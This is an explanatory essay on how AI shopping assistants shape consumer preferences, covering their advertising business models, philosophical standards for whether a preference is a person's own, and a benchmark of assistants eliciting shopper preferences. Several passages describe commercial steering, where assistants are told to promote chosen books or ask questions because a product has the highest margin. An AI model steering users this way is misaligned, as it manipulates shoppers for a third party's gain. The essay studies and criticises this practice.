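# How AI shopping assistants shape preferences, and how to tell a person's own taste from an induced one

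## What shopping assistants do, who pays for them, and what a preference is

An AI shopping assistant is a conversational AI system that asks people about their needs, describes products and recommends some of them. Amazon, OpenAI and several other companies offer one, and hundreds of millions of people use them. Many shoppers start with only a rough idea of what they want and fill in the rest during the conversation, from the questions the assistant asks, the words it uses for each product and the order in which it lists them. So although the companies present these assistants as a way to find what a shopper wants, the assistants may also change it. To judge whether that has happened, we need to know how the systems work, who pays for them, and what exactly in the shopper could have changed.

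### From ranked lists to conversations

Shopping assistants build on recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually based on past behaviour. In a large online shop, the system typically starts by narrowing millions of products to a few hundred candidates, such as items that people with similar purchases bought. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to click on or buy each candidate. The system turns those estimates into a score, sorts the candidates by it, applies the shop's rules (such as removing out-of-stock items and reserving a slot or two for advertisers) and displays the top of the list. It records what the user does next, and those records help train the next version of the model.

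The score can be expected profit rather than the chance of a purchase. Suppose a visitor has a 5% chance of buying one pair of headphones, which would earn the shop $10, and a 3% chance of buying another, which would earn it $30. The first pair is more likely to sell, but the second ranks higher by expected profit, because 3% of $30 is 90 cents and 5% of $10 is only 50 cents. A visitor looking at the list can't tell which rule produced it.

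A conversational assistant also asks questions. In the shopping mode that OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in November 2025, the assistant asks about budget, who the item is for and which features matter, searches the web for a few minutes, and writes a personal buyer's guide (OpenAI, *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, 2025). Along the way, the user can mark products "Not interested" or "More like this". Asking or inferring what a person wants is called elicitation, and it uncovers things that clicks reveal poorly. But asking about a feature also suggests to the user that the feature is worth caring about.

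The assistant also writes much of what the shopper reads. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT may generate simplified product titles and descriptions, summaries of reviews, and labels such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". A "Budget-friendly" label might mean only that reviewers often mention good value, so a cheaper product may well exist. According to the same page, which products appear depends partly on responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. Whatever the model picked up in training about which brands are good can therefore affect which products are considered at all.

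ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations, so a user who has talked about gaming gets laptop suggestions that take gaming into account. OpenAI gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user who once said she dislikes clowns asks for goofy dog costumes, and ChatGPT leaves out clown costumes, although she might have been open to one for the dog. She can correct this by asking for them, but only if she notices they are missing.

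A shopping agent goes further and selects or buys a product on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a way for ChatGPT's agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. It was to be available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. When a shopper approves the single product an agent proposes, researchers learn much less about her preferences than when she compares five products and picks one, because her approval shows only that she didn't object enough to refuse.

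### The products in late 2026 and how much people use them

More than 400 million customers used Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the twelve months to October 2026, and interactions with it grew 570% in a year, according to company results reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also said that US customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This doesn't show that the assistant made anybody spend more, because customers choose whether to use it, and someone about to buy a television has more reason to ask for advice than someone reordering soap.

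OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that "many of them" research products with it, but doesn't say how many. Merchants supply part of what those users see. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers send product feeds and promotions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), and Walmart runs its own app inside the chat. Google offers shopping help in its AI search and its Gemini assistant, and Perplexity, an AI search company, has a shopping product. Meta's agent, Muse, works across many shops, though Amazon blocked it from its site in September. Meta says shopping is already Muse's most common use.

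Buying through an agent is much rarer than asking for advice. In late 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, but it retired the feature in March 2026. Fortune (2026) blamed frequent errors and the fee OpenAI charged merchants, while OpenAI said the first version lacked flexibility. Jassy told analysts in October that few customers shop through outside agents yet because the experience is "still not great". Amazon would rather customers used its own agent, but OpenAI's decision to retire Instant Checkout is consistent with his account.

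Surveys and industry estimates suggest that AI advice already informs a sizeable minority of US purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures of 30 to 45% of US consumers using generative AI to research and compare products, and roughly 23% making an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. A Visa executive quoted in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) said that what people learn from language models influences more than one in five transactions. Visa's figure isn't directly comparable to the 23% because it counts transactions rather than people, and the company gave it while announcing a product for agent payments.

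Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research reported in November by Broderick (2026) in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. This measure can understate the assistants' influence. If an assistant shows every shopper five products and every shopper buys one of them, shoppers have rejected 80% of the suggestions but bought only products the assistant suggested.

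### Where the money comes from

An assistant's owner can earn money from subscriptions, a margin on goods it sells, commissions on goods others sell, or advertising. Amazon earns money in all four ways. Its advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast, but Jassy denied that other companies' shopping agents caused the shortfall. Such agents could plausibly reduce advertising revenue, because a shopper whose agent goes straight to a product doesn't see the sponsored listings.

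OpenAI started with subscriptions, tried a commission through its Instant Checkout fee, and has since moved into advertising. It began testing ads in the United States on its two cheapest plans, Free and Go, on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and by May it was preparing pilots in Britain, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere. At first it promised to show the advertiser most relevant to the chat. By October the ad system was interpreting what a user wants over several turns of conversation and auctioning the ad space, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Amazon's advertisers gained access to ChatGPT in September, according to Hale (2026) in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*.

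In *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its ad test announcement, OpenAI promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also promised to label ads as sponsored and keep them visually separate from the answer. In May 2026, the NAI, an advertising industry body, recorded an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for the best self-driving cars and a Volkswagen ad appeared below the answer, with a line repeating that ads do not influence answers.

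The promise covers ads, but it is less clear whether it covers every other commercial relationship. OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, now says that "Product results are not ads". Another version, apparently older, also says that ChatGPT selects products "independently" and that no OpenAI partnership influences them. The shorter wording is not evidence that partnerships now affect the results, but it leaves an auditor with a narrower claim to hold the company to. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of a newer format, Sponsored Agents, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent that the business pays for.

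OpenAI also reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that the ads don't annoy people, but it is weak evidence that the assistant's answers are independent of advertising, because people don't lose trust over influence they don't notice. Moving a person towards an option for reasons other than that person's interest is called steering, and it is commercially tempting because it can work. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote randomly chosen books, people picked those books nearly three times as often as when a search page ranked them high.

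The companies' own descriptions of their service contain an ambiguity that has nothing to do with ads. OpenAI introduced shopping research as an experience that "helps you find the right products for you". Four months later it described the problem that ChatGPT solves as "figuring out what to buy". The first phrase suggests that the right product is already fixed by what the shopper wants and only needs locating. The second admits that she may still be making up her mind, with the assistant in the room. (To merchants, the same announcement offers "higher-intent shoppers who are closer to making a decision".)

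### The headphones shopper

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for wireless headphones. She wants to listen to podcasts on the train and has about $90 in mind. The assistant asks how much noise cancellation matters to her, which she had not mentioned. It explains that noise-cancelling headphones pick up outside noise with microphones and play a sound that cancels it. It then puts a $160 noise-cancelling pair at the top of the list, labelled "Best for commuters", and she buys it. A week later she tells a friend that she could never go back to headphones without noise cancellation. The assistant may have uncovered a preference she already had, or it may have created one.

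Her choice is the $160 pair she picked on this occasion. Her preference is her ranking of the options, or of their features. The choice reflects that ranking imperfectly, since she may have been in a hurry and taken whatever came first. A taste is a fairly stable preference that holds across many products and occasions. If she has a taste for quiet, it should also show when she picks a dishwasher or a hotel room. A sales record contains only choices, so anyone who uses it to study preferences or tastes has to infer them.

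Customers like her are common. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice hiker who asks for boots by size, price and colour, unaware that boots come in narrow and wide fits or that tread depth affects where one can safely walk. The researchers also asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, one at a time, and every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before saying what they wanted. Psychologists call preferences that people form while choosing "constructed preferences".

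"She came to want noise cancellation" can describe quite different events, and a little arithmetic helps to separate them. Let *t* stand for how much she cares about quiet while listening, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *m* be how far she believes noise cancellation delivers quiet on a train, from 0 to 1, and *b* how well she believes this particular pair does it, also from 0 to 1. Say the extra $70 weighs 5 points with her. The advantage of the dearer pair, in her eyes, is then

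*t* × *m* × *b* − 5

and she buys it if the result is above zero. Here are three conversations that end in the same purchase.

| What the conversation changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the product: she learns that this pair cancels noise well (*b* rises from 0.3 to 1) | 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 − 5 = −2.3 | 10 × 0.9 × 1 − 5 = +4 |
| A belief about what matters: she learns that noise cancellation works on trains (*m* rises from 0.2 to 0.9) | 10 × 0.2 × 1 − 5 = −3 | 10 × 0.9 × 1 − 5 = +4 |
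| A taste: she comes to care more about quiet itself (*t* rises from 3 to 10) | 3 × 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −2.3 | 10 × 0.9 × 1 − 5 = +4 |

She makes the same purchase and ends up with the same opinions each time, so we could not tell from these which conversation took place without knowing what her opinions were beforehand.

The changes also call for different checks. The first two are changes in belief, and a belief can be false. An engineer can measure how much noise the headphones remove, and if the assistant exaggerated, it misled her. The third is a change in how much she cares about quiet, and no measurement can show that 10 is correct and 3 is a mistake. The changes also differ in how many of her choices they affect. News about one pair of headphones affects her view of that pair, a belief about noise cancellation affects her view of every model that has it, and a taste for quiet may affect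 what she chooses in other shops.

These distinctions are less sharp in practice than in the table. A single sentence from an assistant can change all three quantities. And if she cares about quiet only because it helps her rest after work, what looks like a new taste for quiet may be a new belief about what helps her rest. We can often redescribe a change of taste as a change of belief by asking why she wants the thing, until we reach something she wants for its own sake.

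The assistant may have discovered a preference the woman already had, if she cared about quiet all along and didn't know that headphones could provide it. Or she may have barely cared until the question, the label and the top position on the list made her care. Saracay and colleagues built a test for shopping assistants that assumes the first explanation. Each simulated shopper has a fixed target item from the start, and the conversation can make her aware of more of its features but can't change what she would want if she knew everything. This assumption is reasonable for a test, which needs a right answer to score against, but nobody knows the right answer for the woman with the headphones.

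An induced preference is one that a person would not have had without the system's influence. Whether hers was induced depends on the baseline, which is the situation we assume she would have been in without that influence. If she would have learned nothing and bought the $90 pair, the assistant induced her preference, as any honest salesman or well-informed friend would have. If she would have read the same facts in a review by somebody with nothing to sell, and bought the $160 pair anyway, the assistant induced nothing.

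## Choosing a standard for a person's own taste

Two people can agree on what happened in the headphones conversation and still disagree about whether the shopper's new preference is her own, because they apply different standards. One finds a similar shopper who had no assistant and bought the $90 pair, and concludes that the assistant created the preference. The other asks the shopper whether she is glad that she now cares about quiet, and accepts the preference as her own when she says yes. A judge has to choose a standard before measuring anything, because the standard determines whether to use a comparison group or an interview.

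Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes autonomous people as living by their own reasons and motives, undistorted by manipulation or other outside forces. It adds that any plausible account of basic autonomy, the kind that makes people responsible for what they do, must count most adults as having it. Similarly, a standard that almost every purchase fails can't help anyone pick out the purchases that a shopping assistant distorted.

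### What she would want without the assistant

The most obvious standard is what the shopper would want if the assistant had played no part. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) applied a version of it to advertising in *The Dependence Effect*. Economists defended ever-higher production by saying that people urgently want more goods. Galbraith answered that this defence works only if a person's wants are "original with himself". He argued that advertising exists to create wants, and that people also come to want what they see their neighbours enjoying. He concluded that if producing goods creates the desire for them, satisfying that desire is a poor reason to produce them.

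Friedrich Hayek, another economist, replied in a 1961 essay that DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones are probably only food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. If a want were worthless because it came from other people's efforts, all of art would be worthless. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it.

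Galbraith's claim was about how urgent wants are, not whose they are. But Hayek's examples count against both that claim and the claim that an induced want isn't a person's own. A pupil who loves poetry only because of her teacher would not love it without the teacher, yet few people would say the love isn't hers. So comparing a shopper's preferences with and without an assistant can show that a preference is induced, but not that it isn't the shopper's own.

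Hayek also argued that producers influence wants, but no producer has the power to determine what a particular consumer will want, because its rivals are trying to influence her too and she still chooses between their offers. Even if she heard from only one producer, he wrote, the example of other people would soon outweigh that producer's influence. He granted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine wants.

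A shopping assistant weakens both conditions this argument relies on. One system chooses which rival products the shopper sees and writes all of their descriptions. The conversation is also private, so she doesn't learn what it told her neighbours. But she can still open another assistant, visit a shop or ask a friend. How well Hayek's reply applies to shopping assistants depends on how many purchases begin and end in a single chat.

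The verdict also depends on the baseline. If the judge compares the headphones shopper with someone who got no advice, any difference includes the effect of true information. If the judge compares her with someone who read the same facts in a randomly ordered list without the "Best for commuters" label, the difference comes only from the presentation. A regulator worried about steering will usually want the second comparison because it holds the facts constant.

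The standard can also miss influence. If two competing assistants both push the $160 pair, and the shopper would have used one if the other had not existed, then removing either assistant still leaves her wanting noise cancellation. By this comparison, neither assistant induced her preference, although she would not have it if both had been neutral.

### What she wanted before

Another standard could be what the shopper wanted before the conversation began. This works well when people know a product but have trouble controlling their use of it. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) describes an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes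 a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The economists concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance.

The participants' earlier wishes deserve weight here because the participants knew what using a phone was like and kept the limits when they could have dropped them. The headphones shopper's earlier wishes are less informative. She departed from her plan on price, but she had no earlier plan about noise cancellation.

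Holding people to their earlier wishes can also mean holding them to their ignorance. Suppose the novice hiker in Saracay and colleagues' example learns that boots come in different widths and starts wanting a wide pair. By the standard of what he wanted before, the advice took him away from his own preference, although all it did was save him from blisters. (Formal models of changing preferences face the same choice between the earlier person and the later one.)

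One fix is to compare what she wants now with what she would have wanted beforehand if she had known the relevant facts. This gives the right result for the hiker. But it relies on a hypothetical version of her instead of a record of what she wanted, and it assumes that the facts would have led her to one definite answer.

### Preferences that people build while choosing

Psychologists have good evidence that there is often no definite answer to what a person prefers. Paul Slovic reviewed much of it in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. The best-known finding involves pairs of bets, such as an eight-in-nine chance of winning $4 and a one-in-nine chance of winning $40. Many people choose the likely $4 when asked which bet they would rather play, but demand a higher price for the long shot when asked to sell each one. If they had a fixed ranking in mind, both questions would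 put the same bet first. The question seems to shape the ranking, because setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing a bet draws attention to the odds.

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne applied this work to shopping in a 1998 article. They argued that consumers often have no ready-made preferences and build them with whatever method suits the task, such as comparing products on one feature or eliminating those above a certain price. Different methods can favour different products. They also thought that people are more likely to have stable preferences for simple, familiar things. For example, a shopper may know how she likes her coffee but not what she would pay for noise cancellation.

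The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson replied in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea that preferences are constructed too far. He did not doubt that context matters, since his own experiments had shown that shoppers drift towards the middle option in a set. But he argued that people also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things they have not yet come across. The example in his article's title is a "medium" pillow. A shopper may pick it because it sits between soft and firm, but whether she sleeps well on it depends on her neck, not on the other pillows in the shop.

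Both sides accept that people build some preferences on the spot and hold others steadily. They disagree mainly about how much of a preference exists beforehand when a product is new. In the headphones case, both could be right about different parts of the preference. Some people find the low rumble of a train tiring and others hardly notice it, and the shopper probably belonged to one group or the other before she opened the chat. She is much less likely to have already had a rate at which she would trade dollars for quiet. In the earlier arithmetic, part of *t* may have existed before the conversation, while the weight of 5 points on the extra $70 may have formed during it.

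Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be compared on a common scale. The shopper may value both thrift and peaceful journeys without ranking one above the other. If a label then tips her choice, it fills a gap in her preferences without overturning any of them. This suggests a more workable version of the earlier-wishes standard, in which the judge asks whether the new preference serves values she already held. A wish for noise cancellation passes if she already valued peaceful journeys. It would be harder to defend if the assistant had persuaded her that cheap headphones are embarrassing, although she had never cared what strangers thought of her.

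### What she endorses on reflection

If the assistant helped form a preference, we can't decide whether it is the person's own by looking at its origin. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked instead at second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. In a 1971 paper, he described two drug addicts who both want the drug. The unwilling addict also wants not to be moved by this craving, so when he acts on it, he acts against his own will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to be the one that leads her to act.

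To apply this standard, the judge would ask the headphones shopper whether she is glad that she wanted quiet enough to spend another $70. Her remark that she could never go back shows only that the desire is strong, since an addict might say the same about his drug. If she has been trying to spend less on gadgets and wishes she had never learned to care about this one, the desire fails the test. If she is glad to have it, the desire is hers, even if the assistant recommended the headphones only because they earned the shop more money. An assistant can therefore steer someone into a taste that is her own, but this standard doesn't determine whether the steering was acceptable.

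Purchase records can't show which tastes are a person's own. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that choices alone don't reveal what people prefer, and adds his own example of a smoker lighting a cigarette. A bystander can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack.

The most damaging objection is that whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped the approval. Suppose the assistant tells the shopper that people who look after themselves invest in quiet. She may then want the headphones and think well of herself for wanting them. A judge could ask whether she approves of her approval, but the same doubt would arise about that answer, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly. That doesn't help much here, because effective persuasion also leaves people wholehearted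 about what they want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another difficulty, which is that "identifying with" a desire can mean different things. If it means admitting that one has the desire, even the unwilling addict's craving counts as his own. If it means approving of the desire, the standard excludes too much. A man who has loved sugary cereal since childhood and wishes he preferred porridge doesn't approve of his taste, but it is as much his own as any taste he has. Most people also have no second-order desires about many of their purchases, such as dish soap. If a researcher asks a shopper whether she wants to want lemon scent, she will probably construct the answer on the spot.

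### Whether she would accept how the preference arose

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman tried to deal with tainted approval by returning to the history of a person's desires. He agreed that all our values have outside causes. But he pointed out that someone can be conditioned so thoroughly that her desires fit together perfectly and all come from whoever conditioned her. Neither that harmony nor her present approval would reveal the conditioning, so a judge would have to look at how she came to have those desires.

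Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's conditions for autonomy. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception. Christman's standard, unlike Galbraith's, can count the pupil's love of poetry as autonomous even though it came from her teacher, since she would probably not have minded knowing what the teacher was doing.

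For the headphones shopper, the test is to tell her truthfully why the assistant asked about noise cancellation and see how she reacts. If it asks every commuter because many of them return ordinary headphones and complain that they can't hear anything, she will probably find the question considerate. If it asks because the $160 pair has the highest profit margin, she may feel that she would have resisted more had she known. The assistant's words and the headphones she buys are the same in both cases, so anyone judging whether the preference is her own needs to know how the company built and paid for the assistant as well as what the assistant wrote.

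But people can object to how a taste began and still have made it their own. Imagine a man who started listening to jazz to impress a colleague. He didn't notice this motive at the time, would have resisted it if he had, and is embarrassed by it now. Twenty years later, he barely remembers the colleague and plays the saxophone every weekend. Under the 1991 conditions, his love of jazz is not autonomous.

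Christman's later version, from a 2009 book quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), handles the jazz lover better. The test is now how the person would feel about the trait today if she reflected on its history at length, in a variety of conditions and without distortion. She fails if she would be alienated from it, meaning that she would feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The jazz lover passes easily. However, Christman wrote these conditions for "basic organizing values and commitments", and a preference for noise-cancelling headphones is hardly one of those. The conditions suit a change in someone's whole attitude to spending better than a single purchase.

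Quante objects that Christman leaves unclear how alienated a person has to be. The test is as demanding as Frankfurt's wholeheartedness if any unease counts, but so weak that almost everything passes if only a deep rejection counts. A shopper who feels mildly annoyed about the profit margin would fail only if any unease counts.

Quante instead proposes treating people as autonomous by default and requiring reasons from anyone who challenges this. In shopping, this would mean presuming that a preference is the shopper's own until someone produces specific grounds for doubt, such as a false claim or a hidden payment. Auditors would not have to prove that millions of ordinary purchases were authentic. But the evidence for doubt is often in company records, so a company that keeps its records closed would benefit from the presumption.

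### Whether she only adjusted to what was on offer

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) examines one kind of suspicious history in detail. In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. He thinks they are sour because he is convinced he can't have them. His opinion is therefore a poor justification for keeping the grapes from him, even though he loses nothing if we count only satisfied wants, since he doesn't want them. Elster calls preferences that people shape to fit what is possible for them "adaptive preferences".

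The natural way to test the fox's dislike of the grapes is to put them within reach. If he then eats them happily, he disliked them only because he couldn't reach them. An online shop could run a similar test on a customer who learns that leather boots are sold out in her size and then says she never liked them. If she buys a pair when they are back in stock, her dislike was only a response to the shortage.

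The headphones shopper passes Elster's test. The assistant led her to consider spending more than $90, and nothing suggests that she has talked herself out of something she couldn't have. But we can't infer much from this about whether the assistant steered her. The fox rejects grapes he can see, whereas an assistant more often narrows people's options by leaving products out, as when ChatGPT dropped clown costumes from the search for a dog costume. The test misses this because people don't turn against products they have never heard of. To detect it, a judge would have to extend Elster's idea and check whether the preference lasts after the person sees a wider range of products. The shopper might, for example, try $60 earphones with soft tips that block noise without any electronics.

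Adjusting to what is available can also be sensible. Elster distinguishes the fox from a Buddhist or Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. A woman who can't afford a house by the sea may decide to stop longing for one and come to enjoy the park near her flat. Her preference follows her circumstances as closely as the fox's does and would probably change if she won the lottery, but she chose to form it and can explain why. A judge using the grapes test would treat her like the fox unless they also asked her how her preference changed.

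### How recommendations can help people know themselves

All of these standards treat influence mainly as a threat, but Brown argues that recommendations can support a person's authenticity as well as damage it. In his account, authenticity has at least two parts. People are more authentic when they act on desires they reflectively endorse, as in Frankfurt, and when they understand themselves well enough to know what those desires are. Brown accepts that people construct some of their desires. For example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents might not realise she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The question helped create the desire, but acting on that desire would still make her more authentic.

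Brown writes mostly about social media feeds, and traces the harm to the data they use. In one simplified formula he quotes, a predicted share adds ten times as much to a post's score as a predicted like, and a predicted comment adds three times as much. The formula lowers the score of posts that look like clickbait, but it doesn't measure whether users want to be the kind of people who share such posts. Suppose someone watches a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or looked up because his wife was talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case, and may show him more videos like it. People who wish they watched less of something can therefore end up seeing more of it.

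The help comes from what people learn from their recommendations. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people shouldn't let algorithms make up their minds for them. Brown agrees that simple deference would be a mistake, but says that House used the recommendations to raise a question and then answered it herself.

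The same process can also mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women because of her neighbourhood. Not knowing the reason, she concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. She could easily have avoided this mistake if the system had shown her what "users like you" meant.

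The assistant's question about noise cancellation could have worked like the colleague's question to the lawyer. If it reminded the shopper that she turns up the volume in every tunnel and comes home with a headache, she learned something about herself. If she saw "Best for commuters" and decided that she must be someone who needs noise cancellation, she is closer to Farah, because she doesn't know what the label is based on. On Brown's account, then, the judge can also ask whether the shopper can give a true reason for her preference from her own life.

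House's case is one person's report, and Farah and the lawyer are invented, so these examples show what can happen but not how often. Brown also notices a tension in his own view. The more people control their recommendations, the less often they will encounter something that makes them reconsider who they are. House, for example, would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Giving a shopper exactly what she requested respects her wishes, but it may not help her learn what else she would like.

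### Which standards can be measured

| Standard | Headphones shopper | Where it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she would want without the assistant | Depends on what replaces the assistant | Pupil who loves poetry because of a teacher | Compare randomly chosen groups with and without the assistant |
| What she wanted before | Departed from her budget; had no view on noise cancellation | Hiker who learns that boots come in widths | Record wishes before the first message |
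| What she endorses on reflection | Hers if she is glad to care about quiet | Conversation that produces both the desire and the approval | Ask her, preferably later and away from the assistant |
| Whether she would accept how it arose | Depends on why the assistant asked its question | Jazz lover with an embarrassing motive | Tell her the true history and see whether she changes her mind |
| Whether she only adjusted to what was on offer | Passes | Woman who decides to stop wanting a house by the sea | Offer the missing options and see whether she switches |
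| Whether she endorses it and understands herself (Brown) | Hers if she is glad of it and her reason is true of her own life | Shopper who controls her recommendations so tightly that she discovers nothing | Ask for her reasons and check them |

The comparison with no assistant is the easiest to measure well, but it gives results only for groups. Suppose a company randomly keeps 1,000 shoppers off its assistant, and 300 of them want noise cancellation. Among another 1,000 who use the assistant, 500 want noise cancellation. Leaving chance variation aside, at least 200 of those 500 would not have wanted it without the assistant. The number could be higher, because the assistant may also have put some people off noise cancellation, which would partly hide its effect. Nobody can tell which users these are, so a judge can say only that a particular user's preference for noise cancellation has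 at least a 40% chance of having been induced by the assistant.

An individual shopper's earlier wishes can be measured, but only if somebody records them before she talks to the assistant. Her memory of them afterwards is poor evidence, because her new opinion may colour it. A survey that asks how much she cares about noise cancellation also raises the topic, just as the assistant would, so it is safer to ask her to describe what she wants in her own words, or to ask about values such as quiet and thrift.

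Testing for adjustment only requires offering a wider choice of products, which any shop could do. Endorsement and acceptance of history are harder to test because both depend on what people say about themselves. Testing acceptance of history also requires the company to disclose why the assistant behaved as it did. Even then, a researcher observes a single reaction in one session, whereas Christman's later conditions call for sustained reflection in a variety of circumstances. It therefore makes sense to start with random comparisons and earlier records, which show whether the assistant changed anything, and to interview only people whose preferences probably did change.

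## Tracing how one conversation forms a preference

A random comparison can show that an assistant changed what shoppers want, but not which part of the conversation did it. The conversations are short, though, which makes the cause easier to look for. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Rufus, the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping. They averaged 1.9 messages and less than six minutes per session. The shopper typically writes a sentence or two, and the assistant supplies the questions, examples, explanations, shortlist and product descriptions. Each of these can change what she wants in a different way.

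### The first request

A shopper's first request contains the features she already knows about and thinks worth mentioning. The headphones shopper mentioned podcasts, the train and $90. The assistant has to guess or ask about everything else, so a vague request gives it more influence than a detailed one.

Shoppers don't always write the first request themselves. Amazon shows sponsored prompts in its search results and on product pages, and clicking one opens a conversation with Alexa for Shopping. Shopifreaks' *Amazon reveals pricing and measurement details for sponsored ads inside Rufus* (2026) describes a leaked pitch deck with a prompt asking why the shopper should choose a particular brand's shirt. Clicking it would start the conversation with reasons to buy that brand, before the shopper has said what she wants from a shirt. Amazon's system writes the prompts from product pages and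 campaign data, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping prompts are now billable* (2026). Amazon enrols advertisers automatically and has charged them for each click since 25 March 2026.

Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that, of the shoppers who use a prompt, nearly 20% go on chatting about the brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions by 6%. The 20% figure covers only people who were curious enough to click, so it doesn't show that the prompt created their interest. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon’s AI* calls the format's results poor. Both accounts could be right, since a 6% increase adds few sales when there were few to begin with.

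### How assistants help people form preferences

Saracay and colleagues built CoPref, a model of what happens after a shopper's first request. They use "preference state" to mean the set of features the shopper has an opinion on. This set starts small and grows when the assistant helps her form an opinion on another feature.

What helps depends on the feature. The researchers borrow three categories from information economics:

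- **Search features**, such as price and size, need only a question, because the shopper can already say what she wants.
- **Experience features** need examples, because she knows what she likes only when she sees it. The cut of a collar might be one.
- **Credence features** need an explanation, because she lacks the knowledge to form an opinion. Few people can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until somebody explains the difference between the two fabrics.

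If the assistant asks a novice about lyocell without explaining it, her preference state stays the same. At the end of the conversation, she chooses the product that best matches the opinions she has formed about features, and ignores any feature she has no opinion on.

The researchers tested these ideas in their sweater study. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Over the whole session, 44% asked for both kinds of help and 56% for only one. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't work from a fixed list of features to explain.

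However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference. A participant who looks at some pictures and writes "crew neck" may have recognised something she always liked or picked the best of what she saw. Showing different pictures to different people would help separate these explanations, because an existing taste should show up whichever pictures people see.

The order of questions and examples may matter too. In a preliminary user study reported in *When and How to Ask* (2026), people preferred questions about features early in a conversation and example products later, once their wishes were more concrete. An assistant that follows this pattern uses the answers to its first questions to choose its examples. If it asks about noise cancellation first, it will probably show headphones that differ in noise cancellation.

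### Why a good assistant has to shape preferences

Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref to build CoShop, a test with 300 simulated shoppers, each based on a real person's history of buying clothes, rating films or rating books. The target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. An assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences formed by then, and the assistant succeeds if the pick is the target.

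Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. The best result through conversation in any category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The assistants searched well but were poor at teaching shoppers about the products. None volunteered technical explanations, so the shoppers never formed opinions on credence features. When the assistants described example products, they often repeated features the shopper had already mentioned. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced the assistants' product descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

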